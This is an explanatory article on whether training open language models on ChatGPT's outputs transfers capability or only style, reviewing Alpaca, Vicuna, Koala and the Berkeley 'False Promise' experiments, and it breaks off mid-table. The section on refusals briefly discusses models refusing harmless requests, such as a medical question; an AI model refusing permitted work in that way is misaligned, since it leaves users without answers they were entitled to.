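# Whether imitating proprietary language models transfers capability or only style

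## What it means to imitate a proprietary model

Model imitation means training one language model on the answers of another, usually a commercial one whose owner sells access but keeps the model itself secret. Since early 2023, developers have used the answers of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and their successors to build cheaper models. These copies often write much like the original, but researchers disagree about whether they also gain its knowledge and problem-solving ability or mainly imitate its style. The answer affects how long a company can hold a technical lead and how anyone should test a cheap model that looks as good as an expensive one.

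### From base model to assistant

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may write more questions like it. LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023, was a base model.

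Post-training covers everything after that. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a sequence that starts with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning (further training) on a chosen set of prompts and answers. Developers then train a reward model to score answers and use several methods, including reinforcement learning, to push the assistant towards answers that score well.

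Pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement of an early ChatGPT imitation, puts the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA at 135,000 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning it into Vicuna took eight GPUs one day, or 192 GPU-hours, about a seven-hundredth as much. If that fine-tuning could transfer ChatGPT's capabilities, nobody would need to pay for the pretraining.

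The owner of a proprietary assistant keeps its base model and fine-tuning data secret and offers access through an API, an interface that takes in text and sends text back. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) lists what the user cannot see: the training data, the architecture and the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. An imitator fine-tunes a publicly available base model on the assistant's answers. The answers are a fairly good substitute for the secret fine-tuning data, but in 2023 the public base model was usually weaker than the secret one. Most of the dispute is about whether answers alone can make up that difference.

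Providers withhold more of the output of newer models. Many of these models write a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before the final answer. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace, and customers get either a summary from a different model or nothing. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, has also listed token probabilities as unavailable for the reasoning models.

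### What the training rewards

The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

At each position, the student assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the teacher produced. A probability near 1 gives a loss near 0, while a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3. These losses are summed only over the tokens in the answer. LMSYS and Gudibande and colleagues both excluded the user's words, and *SODA* (2026) describes this as standard practice.

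The loss formula gives every token the same weight, whether it belongs to a stock phrase or states a decisive fact. Suppose the teacher answers "Great question! The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma", and the student gives a probability of 0.05 to "Great" and 0.05 to "Dodoma" (treating each as one token). Each adds about 3 to the loss, and training pushes up the scores of both tokens equally.

Stylistic patterns also recur in the training data far more often than individual facts. "Great question!" may open thousands of training answers, and the habit fits any prompt. "Dodoma" may appear once, and learning it helps only with questions about Tanzania. A student can therefore remove much of its total loss by learning openings, headings and sentence patterns while still favouring Dar es Salaam over Dodoma as Tanzania's capital. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language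 Model Fine-tuning* (2024) reports a similar difference in data for training AI agents, where the student learns the boilerplate easily but its loss on the reasoning tokens stays higher.

In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested which tokens in a correct maths solution determine its final answer. At each position, they replaced the token with the model's second and third choices and let the model finish the solution each time. They marked the original token as critical if every replacement led to a wrong answer. Usually, fewer than 12% of tokens were critical. Swapping "calculate" for "determine", for example, made no difference. Training only on the critical tokens took one 7-billion-parameter model to an average of 59.2% on eleven maths tests, compared with 52.8% for training on all tokens, though a LLaMA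 model gained only half a point. The student model generated the solutions itself instead of learning from a teacher's, so these results are evidence about the training loss and only indirectly about imitation.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a proprietary teacher, GPT-5-Chat, to compare ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers with a method that rewards the student when a second model cannot tell the student's answers from the teacher's. The fine-tuned student's answers shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat's, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored them lower (50.6 against 52.1). They concluded that fine-tuning tends to make the student memorise local wording. The gap is small and a judge's score doesn't measure correctness, but the direction of the gap fits the arithmetic above.

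Weighting all tokens equally is still the sensible default because, as *VCORE* (2025) explains, it gives an unbiased estimate of the overall gradient for next-token prediction. But training a model to predict a teacher's text well on average is different from training it to perform well on the teacher's tasks.

### Copying text and copying probabilities

Distillation here means any training of a student model on a teacher model's outputs or token probabilities. Imitation is distillation when only the teacher's text is available. Other researchers use these terms differently. Ye and colleagues call the text-only case black-box distillation, while Gudibande and colleagues treat imitation as related to distillation but separate from it, because a distiller normally knows how the teacher was built.

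With access to the probabilities, the student can match the teacher's whole distribution $q$ at every position, and the loss becomes a sum of divergences:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t} D\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

$D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. If the teacher gives Dodoma a probability of 0.90 and Dar es Salaam 0.08, a student trained on those probabilities learns the right answer and also which wrong answer is close. An imitator is trained only on the word "Dodoma". The derivation in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the teacher's distribution then collapses to a single token with probability 1, and the loss reduces to the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

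In principle, an imitator could recover the teacher's probabilities from text alone. If it sampled endless answers to each prompt, the average fine-tuning loss would be lowest when the student's probabilities equalled the teacher's. But an imitator typically pays for one answer per prompt, which gives a much noisier estimate of those probabilities. Companies that own the teacher can read its probabilities directly. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes laboratories training several specialists, such as mathematics or coding models, from one base model and then distilling them into a single student with feedback on every token.

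Imitators also differ in how much they try to copy. Task-specific imitation covers one kind of request, such as judging the sentiment of tweets or answering short questions about Wikipedia subjects. Broad imitation means trying to match the teacher on every kind of request. It requires extremely varied prompts, and the student must also generalise as the teacher does to requests outside that set. Success at task-specific imitation is weak evidence that broad imitation will work.

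### Style, knowledge and skill

The first answer below correctly states how old Marie Curie was when she won her first Nobel Prize. Each of the three rewrites after it changes one thing.

| Changed | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36. She was born in 1867 and won in 1903. | Correct |
| Style | Great question! Marie Curie was 36 years old at the time. She was born in 1867 and received the prize in 1903. I hope this helps! | Still correct |
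| Factual knowledge | 44. She was born in 1867 and won in 1911. | Wrong date (1911 was her second prize), sound subtraction |
| Skill | 46. She was born in 1867 and won in 1903. | Right dates, wrong subtraction |

Style is anything in an answer that can change without affecting its correctness, such as tone, length, layout and stock phrases. Factual knowledge consists of particular facts that a model can recall without being given them. A skill is a procedure that a model can apply to new cases, such as subtracting one year from another. Capability is knowledge and skill together, measured by correct results on tasks. Knowledge and skill can be hard to tell apart, because a model might have memorised that Curie was 36 rather than calculated it. Asking about an invented person, with the dates supplied, would test the subtraction without relying on memorised facts about that person.

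Written reasoning steps are harder to classify as style or capability. On the Curie question, they are only presentation for a strong model, which answers 36 with or without them. On a long problem, the steps also affect the answer, because a language model produces each token from the ones before it. Anthropic gives much the same reason for having Claude work through a problem first: a model that answers in a single pass has no chance to check its work or change course. If deleting the steps makes the answers worse, the steps are not style under the definition above.

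A student model can learn to write out its working without gaining a new skill. It may copy only the style, such as numbered steps and a "therefore", while the steps themselves are wrong. Or it may already be able to do each step but never have written them down, in which case writing them down would raise its accuracy. Researchers call this elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. A higher test score alone is not enough to distinguish elicitation from a newly learned procedure.

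Six tests recur in this literature:

- Natural Questions has short factual questions that people typed into Google, such as the name of the bird in *The Lion King*, and mostly measures factual knowledge.
- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics, and mixes knowledge with skill.
- HumanEval asks for short Python functions and runs each one against test cases.
- GSM8K has school-level arithmetic word problems that take several steps.
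- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a banned word.
- MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, and a strong model, originally GPT-4, scores the replies.

The first five have a fixed standard of success, but MT-Bench depends on a judge's opinion, as did nearly all the early evidence for imitation.

### The copies of 2023

LLaMA's weights leaked within a week of its launch, and imitations soon followed. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that a Stanford group released on 13 March 2023. The group started from 175 human-written examples and prompted text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, to generate 52,000 instructions with answers, for under $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours and cost under $100. Five of the group then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing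 which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89, a win rate (the share of comparisons a model wins) of just over half.

According to the same announcement, Alpaca's answers were short because text-davinci-003's were, and it often invented facts, even compared with that model. For example, it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital. The group limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

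A team from several universities released Vicuna at the end of March. They trained it for about $300 on roughly 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, and claimed that it reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. To measure this, the team had GPT-4 help write 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, and then rate pairs of answers out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points in total to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

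The 92% is the ratio of two total scores given by GPT-4. Base LLaMA, which had no training as an assistant, scored 513 out of 800, so zero on this scale is far below any model in the comparison. Vicuna's own total ranged from 638 to 704 depending on which model it was compared with. LMSYS also admitted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and maths, where a wrong answer should lose the most points. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote to the headline, but the 92% figure spread more widely than that caveat.

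Koala followed on 3 April from BAIR, Berkeley's AI laboratory. Its model card, *Koala*, describes it as a modification of base LLaMA for academic research only. In its makers' evaluation, human raters preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference in more than half of cases.

That figure reached a wide audience through a leaked Google memo. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they did not agree with it. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, named the memo's author as Luke Sernau and dated it to early April. A moat, in Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors. Sernau argued that Google had none, because outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10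 million and 540 billion. Sernau expected cheap fine-tunings to accumulate until they outweighed a larger model's head start, and considered the best of them "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT".

The memo called Vicuna's evaluation suspect and relied instead on Koala's human ratings to claim that the models were indistinguishable, but those ratings also recorded which answer people liked. *The False Promise*, which soon followed, has eight authors, including all seven people behind Koala. It scored imitation models on correct answers as well as on preference, and found that broad imitation had closed little or none of the gap with the proprietary model.

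## The Berkeley experiments on imitating ChatGPT

The Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala teams each compared a finished student with a commercial model. Such a comparison can't separate what the copied answers contributed from what the base model could already do. Gudibande and colleagues varied the two separately, training one base model on increasing amounts of ChatGPT's output and different base models on the same kind of output. They then scored the students on questions with known answers. A revised version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, added a maths test and a summarisation task. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and the largest student had 13 billion parameters.

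### Students, data and tests

The students started as GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (an OpenAI model from 2019), LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-13B. For broad imitation, the team collected ChatGPT's answers for free from places where people had already posted them:

- about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, out of an original 90,000 that included duplicates and non-English text
- about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3, a public collection that sets human and ChatGPT answers side by side
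- about 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on two Discord servers.

They named the result ShareGPT-Mix and used subsets of it to vary the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. The requests were varied. On BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, the average request overlapped 8% with its nearest neighbour in the set, compared with 61% in an older instruction dataset of similar size. Of the 50 ShareGPT requests the team sorted by hand, 31% asked for a piece of writing, 16% for code and 16% for an answer to a general question.

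For task-specific imitation, they targeted Natural Questions. They took ten question-answer pairs from its validation set, showed ChatGPT five at random, and asked it to write more questions and answers of the same kind, with the questions in lower case and about Wikipedia-like subjects, and the answers a few words long. Repeating this gave 6,000 pairs.

Training was conventional. The team split conversations into blocks of 2,048 tokens and made one pass through the data in batches of 32, using a single server with eight GPUs.

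The original benchmarks were MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions, and the ICLR version added GSM8K. On MMLU, the team compared the probabilities that the student model gave to the answer letters, so a wordy style did not lower its score. Natural Questions used exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to one on a reference list, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles.

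### More data and larger base models

As the imitation training set grew to 150 million tokens, the 13B student's benchmark scores stayed near or fell below those of untuned LLaMA-13B, with a clear drop on Natural Questions. Crowd workers still rated about 70% of the student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the declines come from a mismatch between conversational training data and terse benchmark questions. They leave open whether mixing some pretraining data into the fine-tuning would prevent the declines.

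By contrast, the students' benchmark scores rose steadily as the base model changed from GPT-2 to LLaMA-7B to LLaMA-13B. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* presents this difference as its main result. It concludes that open models trailed ChatGPT because their base models were weaker, and that better fine-tuning data would not close the gap.

Untuned models also improve with size. According to *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on the base models, accuracy on MMLU rises from 35.1% at 7 billion parameters to 46.9% at 13 billion and 63.4% at 65 billion, and accuracy on GSM8K rises from 11.0% to 17.8% and 50.9% at the same sizes. A student built on a larger model would therefore score higher even if it learned nothing from ChatGPT. The rising curve is good evidence that pretraining matters a great deal, but it doesn't show whether larger students learn more from ChatGPT.

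It also has only three points, and the lowest is GPT-2, which was four years older than LLaMA and differed from it in much more than size. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that it uses size as a stand-in for the quality of the base model.

### Broad and task-specific data on one test

Natural Questions is where the study compares the two kinds of imitation directly. ChatGPT scored 31, so the share of the gap that a student closed is

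$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{base model}}{31 - \text{base model}}$$

| Base model | Imitation data | Score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 17 | |
| LLaMA-7B | Broad | 10 | −50% |
| LLaMA-7B | Task-specific | 22 | 36% |
| LLaMA-13B | None | 20 | |
| LLaMA-13B | Broad | 15 | −45% |
| LLaMA-13B | Task-specific | 27 | 64% |

Training on broad data made both students worse than the models they started from, while training on 6,000 short, task-specific question-answer pairs closed almost two thirds of the gap between the untuned 13B model and ChatGPT. The 7B student trained on task-specific data scored 22, above the untuned 13B model's 20. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that an imitator can feasibly copy one specific behaviour but not ChatGPT's whole range.

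The summarisation task in the ICLR version complicates this. The team trained students on ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 Reddit posts, then tested the students on news articles. They scored the students' summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one.

| Base model | No imitation | Broad data | Task-specific data | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 22.2 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 39.9 |
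| LLaMA-13B | 27.3 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 39.9 |

The paper calls the improvement from broad data slight. But by the measure used above, broad data closed 37% of the gap for the 7B student, nearly as much as the 40% from task-specific data. For the 13B student it closed 27%, compared with 51% from task-specific data. These gains are hard to reconcile with the sentence, carried over from the 2023 version, that reports no improvement from broad data on any benchmark.

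Some of the gain may come from form, since a base model that rambles on after its summary would lose points. The results on ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, also suggest this, because broad data closed only 22% of that gap at 7B and 5% at 13B. Summarising also requires no recalled facts, because the article is in the prompt. So broad imitation helped on a task where the student needed to know what kind of answer to give, and hurt on one where it needed a fact in a rigid format.

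### What the Natural Questions scores measure

Exact-match scoring could account for much of the table even if the students' knowledge did not change. If the reference answer is "1995", a model that replies "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" gets no credit. ShareGPT-Mix trains a student to answer in full sentences like this, while the 6,000 synthetic pairs train it to answer in a few words.

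Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how large this effect can be. They put 301 of the questions to text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that Alpaca copied, and had people check the answers. Both rows below use the same model weights and differ only in the prompt.

| Prompt | Exact match | Correct according to people |
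|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| 64 sample questions and short answers first | 33.9% | 75.8% |

The sample answers raised the exact-match score by 21 points and real accuracy by about 4. The changes in the Berkeley table are 5 to 7 points, so format could account for all of them.

ChatGPT's own score of 31 also partly reflects the scoring method. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) checked ChatGPT's answers to about 3,000 of these questions by hand in April 2023 and judged 73% correct. "64% of the gap" therefore refers only to exact-match scores, and the gap in knowledge could be larger or smaller.

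The Berkeley team tried to prevent the problem with a prompt that asks for "one to two words at most". If the broad students followed it, chattiness explains little. But Gudibande and colleagues report neither sample answers nor a hand-checked score for these students. They also describe the prompt inconsistently, since the text mentions three examples but the caption of the results table calls the test zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contained none.

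The published scores of the base models make this inconsistency important. With no examples in the prompt, Meta measured 16.8 for LLaMA-7B and 20.1 for LLaMA-13B, which round to the Berkeley baselines of 17 and 20. The same models do much better once the prompt contains a few sample questions and answers:

| Model | No examples | 5 examples | 64 examples | After task-specific imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
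| LLaMA-7B | 16.8 | 22.0 | 26.1 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.1 | 28.1 | 31.9 | 27 |

Putting five examples in the prompt improved LLaMA's score about as much as fine-tuning it on 6,000 of ChatGPT's answers. With 64 examples, the 13B model without fine-tuning slightly exceeded the score of 31 that the Berkeley team recorded for ChatGPT. Prompts differ between laboratories, so the match to within a point or so is partly luck. Even so, the simplest explanation for the study's successful result is that the synthetic pairs taught LLaMA to give short answers containing facts it had already learned in pretraining. The pairs probably did little else, since 6,000 pairs about miscellaneous subjects can contain few of the facts needed to answer a separate set of several thousand questions.

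This reading weakens the paper's claim that task-specific imitation "distilled" something from ChatGPT, because any source of short, correct answers might have worked as well. But it supports the paper's broader view that a modest amount of fine-tuning draws out knowledge a model already has and adds little to it. The paper also warns that training a student model on facts it lacks may teach it to guess.

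The seed questions are a smaller worry. All ten came from the Natural Questions validation set, whose 3,610 questions researchers commonly use as the test. One seed question also appears as an example in the evaluation prompt. If all ten were in the test, they could add at most 0.3 points to a score. ChatGPT might also have reproduced other real test questions from memory when asked for similar ones. The team removed duplicates among the generated pairs but describes no check against the test questions.

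### The argument for better base models

The paper's advice to open-source developers rests on a chain of claims:

1. ChatGPT's base model captured far more knowledge and skill from the web than LLaMA did.
2. Pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities, and light fine-tuning mostly helps the model use them.
3. Imitation data is tiny compared with pretraining data. The authors give a ratio of a thousand to one as an example, and for their own students it was more extreme: Meta trained LLaMA-13B on a trillion tokens, about 6,700 times the largest imitation set.
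4. Imitation can therefore improve a task that the data covers heavily, but matching ChatGPT on everything would take a dataset much closer in size to a pretraining corpus.
5. Developers who want open models to catch up should build better base models, through scale, better pretraining data or better pretraining methods, instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers.

The team could not inspect ChatGPT's base model, so they inferred the first claim from test scores. They concede that those scores may be inflated, because OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT on some benchmark questions. The evidence for the fourth claim is more doubtful, because two other groups trained LLaMA on ShareGPT conversations in the same year and did see capability scores rise.

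Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuned LLaMA on twelve different instruction datasets, including a reconstruction of the ShareGPT data behind Vicuna. Their results allow a direct comparison between adding imitation data and switching to a larger base model:

| Test | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-13B trained on ShareGPT | LLaMA-65B, untuned | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
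| MMLU | 42.3 | 49.3 | 58.7 | 67.9 |
| GSM8K | 14.5 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 76.0 |
| HumanEval, ten attempts | 28.6 | 34.1 | 46.9 | 88.4 |

Imitation closed 27% of the gap to ChatGPT on MMLU, 20% on GSM8K and 9% on HumanEval, more than the "little to none" reported in the Berkeley abstract. Part of the MMLU gain may again be elicitation, since this test put no examples in the prompt, and Meta reports that untuned LLaMA-13B scores 46.9 with five examples. The same training lowered the student's score on a multilingual reading test from 43.2 to 30.5, much like the losses the Berkeley team saw on Natural Questions.

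*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) contradicts the flat curves more directly, because it tested models on MMLU with five examples in the prompt, as the Berkeley team did, and varied the amount of training data. Untuned LLaMA-7B scored 35.2. Vicuna versions of it scored 37.3 after training on 4.8 million tokens of ShareGPT conversations, 44.1 after 184 million and 47.1 after 370 million. The 13B model's score rose from 47.0 to 52.1.

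The largest of these training sets is more than twice the Berkeley maximum, but size can't be the whole explanation, because training on 184 million tokens, only slightly above that maximum, already produced a 9-point gain. The groups also used different data mixtures and training settings, and none of the three papers isolates the cause. It seems safest to attribute the complete lack of improvement to the Berkeley recipe, and to treat the remaining gap to ChatGPT as the finding common to all three groups.

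The independent results support the Berkeley advice on that gap. In the comparison above, moving from 13 to 65 billion parameters without imitation raised scores 2.3 to 3.3 times as much as the ShareGPT data did. Wang, Ivison and colleagues also trained a 65B student, five times the size of the largest Berkeley student, on ShareGPT. It reached 59.0 on GSM8K and 56.2 on HumanEval, still well short of ChatGPT.

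They supplied the missing test of base-model quality too, by holding size roughly constant. They trained four base models of about 7 billion parameters on one mixture of human-written and GPT-written answers, and averaged the results over six tests:

| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 22.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 26.2 |
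| LLaMA-7B | 1 trillion | 38.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.7 |

The average score doubled from the weakest base model to the strongest, with the same fine-tuning data and almost the same model size. This supports the Berkeley conclusion better than the Berkeley size curve does, though the four models differ in more than the amount of pretraining text.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues were nevertheless more hopeful about imitation. They found that different datasets improved different abilities, so they expected significant gains from imitation data that covered a wide enough range of skills. That is compatible with the fourth claim in the Berkeley argument, which allows for success with enough coverage. The two groups disagree about how much data that would take, and the Berkeley test can't settle the question because it stopped at 150 million tokens of whatever people had posted online.

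The advice also doesn't account for compute. Gudibande and colleagues call better base models the "higher leverage" option (the "highest" in the 2023 version), but they compare only the size of the gains. Meta trained LLaMA-65B for about 21 days on 2,048 GPUs, or roughly a million GPU-hours, about 5,000 times what Vicuna's fine-tuning took. Imitation added much less capability in total, but probably far more per GPU-hour.

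On MMLU, imitation could rival the gain from a new generation of base model. Fine-tuning on the largest ShareGPT set raised the original LLaMA 7B's score by 12 points. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on LLaMA's successor, reports 45.3 for the untuned 7B model, 10 points above the original, after twice as much pretraining. Imitation would still be a sensible choice for a small developer who can't afford to pretrain a model. The advice to improve base models instead makes most sense for open-source developers as a group, since one good public base model lets everyone who fine-tunes it build a better model.

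The study's method also limits how far its conclusion extends. The students learned only by predicting ChatGPT's text. Gudibande and colleagues point out that an imitator could use the teacher to score the student's own attempts and train on those scores with reinforcement learning, or could select questions more cleverly instead of collecting whatever was on the web. ChatGPT in early 2023 also gave fairly short explanations, and students trained on much longer written reasoning have since made far larger gains.

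The ICLR version is more cautious, although its title still includes the phrase "false promise." According to the 2023 abstract, "model imitation is a false promise" and only an unwieldy amount of data or a better base model could bridge the gap. According to the 2024 abstract, imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but adding more imitation data alone cannot close the gap.

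The commercial conclusion is the same in both versions and narrower than the title suggests. This kind of copying poses little threat to a company whose advantage is a better base model. It is a greater threat to a company that fine-tunes a publicly available base model on secret data, because a rival can start from the same base model and copy the effects of the fine-tuning from the fine-tuned model's answers.

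## What counts as style, and how much of it is copied

Crowd workers rated the Berkeley student models highly, even though the models' benchmark scores had improved little or not at all. Gudibande and colleagues argue that this happened because the models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its content. Testing that explanation requires a measure of style that doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct.

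### Five measures of ChatGPT's style

The team gave ChatGPT and the students the same prompts and compared the answers on five features, none of which involves checking a fact. ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, so even a perfect copy would fall short of a full score. As a rough ceiling, the team compared ChatGPT's answer with a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. The share of the distance that a student covered is then

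$$\text{share covered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{LLaMA}}{\text{second ChatGPT answer} - \text{LLaMA}}$$

The middle columns give results after training on 20, 80 and 150 million tokens.

| Feature | LLaMA | 20M | 80M | 150M | Second ChatGPT answer | Share covered at 150M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
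| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The student picked up most of the style early. At 20 million tokens, it had covered about 70% or more of the distance to the teacher on every feature except lists, where it had covered 53%. The next 130 million tokens added only 2.1 points of word overlap. This is consistent with a training loss that favours frequent patterns.

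The list score counts only prompts where ChatGPT wrote a list, so a student that answered every prompt with a list would score 100%. Word overlap depends partly on content as well as style, because two correct answers to the same question tend to share names and numbers. This may be why word overlap shows the largest remaining gap.

A bigger problem is that base LLaMA often doesn't answer the question at all, so almost any training as an assistant would raise these scores. The table includes no student trained on human answers or on another assistant's, so it can't show whether the students learned ChatGPT's particular style or the general style of an assistant.

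### A wrong answer in the right layout

The paper's main illustration is the question "How does actor critic improve over REINFORCE?" Both methods train a program by trial and error. REINFORCE adjusts the program's policy (its rule for choosing actions) according to the total reward it collected, which varies a lot by luck. Actor-critic methods add a critic, a second component that estimates how much reward to expect. Judging actions against that estimate makes learning steadier.

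| Part of the answer | ChatGPT | Imitation model |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Introduces actor-critic as an extension of REINFORCE | Introduces it as an improvement on REINFORCE |
| Middle | Three numbered points, including the critic's role in reducing variance | Four bullet points, all of which misdescribe REINFORCE |
| Ending | A paragraph beginning "Overall" | A paragraph beginning "Overall" |

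REINFORCE has one policy and no critic, but the imitation model's output described it as using a separate critic and a separate actor for each action. The output also described the policy and the actor as being learned separately, although they are the same thing.

Gudibande and colleagues call the answer completely inaccurate. That is slightly harsh, because the opening sentence is a fair description, but a student would learn nothing true from it about the difference between the methods. The answer would still do well on the style measures, because it has the list, the summary and the confident tone, and it uses the right vocabulary of actors, critics, policies and values. Gudibande and colleagues chose this example, so it shows what the failure looks like but not how often it happens.

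### Whose style the students learn

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) supplies the comparison missing from the Berkeley table. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which of five assistants (2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) had written an answer. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They then altered the answers to find out which features made the models identifiable.

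| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full answer | 97.1% |
| The words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Only the layout, with all text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

The layout test isolates style well because no content remains. The paraphrases show that models also differ in what they include. ChatGPT, for example, tended to explain at length, while Claude kept to the main points. Level of detail still counts as style here, provided the answer stays correct.

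Two fine-tuning experiments then separated the teacher's influence from the base model's. Sun and colleagues first trained two base models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. They also trained one base model on Llama's answers and, separately, on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two resulting students apart 98.9% of the time. So students pick up the style of their particular teacher, which largely overrides the differences between base models.

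Shared vocabulary is a poor way to detect copied style. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 students on the answers of five possible teachers. The similarity between a student's text and a teacher's barely helped identify the right teacher, scoring about 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. Sequences of four parts of speech worked better, identifying the teacher 51% to 71% of the time depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing. Students apparently pick up sentence patterns from their teacher, while much of the vocabulary comes from the question.

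### Refusals and toxicity

The Berkeley team also counted safety behaviour as style. They tested the students on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead language models to write offensive continuations, and scored the results with Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater. Students trained on more ChatGPT output wrote less toxic text because they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does. An imitator therefore gets the effect of OpenAI's safety training without paying people to write the examples.

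Refusal fits poorly under "style". "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is a stock phrase, but the decision to use it determines whether the user gets an answer. A model that refuses a harmless medical question gives no answer where it could have given a correct one. Refusing well also takes some skill, because the model has to recognise harmful requests it has never seen. It seems better to treat refusal as a policy about which requests to answer, and to measure it separately from both style and capability.

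There is a little evidence that a student model doesn't simply pick up its teacher's refusal habits along with the rest of the teacher's manner. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, trained a small Qwen model on between 500 and 4,000 randomly chosen answers from a larger one. As the number of answers grew, the similarity in meaning between student and teacher rose steadily from 0.834 to 0.863, but their agreement on whether to refuse moved between 86% and 88% with no clear trend. However, the student was already an assistant with its own refusal habits, so it had less to learn from its teacher than LLaMA had from ChatGPT.

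### Telling the student from the teacher

Hasan's main test borrows from cryptography. A classifier sees a prompt and an answer and guesses whether the teacher or the student wrote it. Its advantage is the distance between its accuracy and guessing:

$$\text{advantage} = \left|\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

A student counts as indistinguishable from its teacher up to a limit $\epsilon$ if no classifier of a stated type, with a stated number of queries and amount of computation, has an advantage above $\epsilon$ at telling them apart. The result holds only for the prompts and classifiers tried, and a better classifier could overturn it.

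Hasan used two pairs of open models, each with a teacher of 3 billion parameters and a smaller student from the same family. Training on 4,000 answers made the students harder to detect:

| Student | Classifier | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | DistilBERT | 77.8% | 59.8% |
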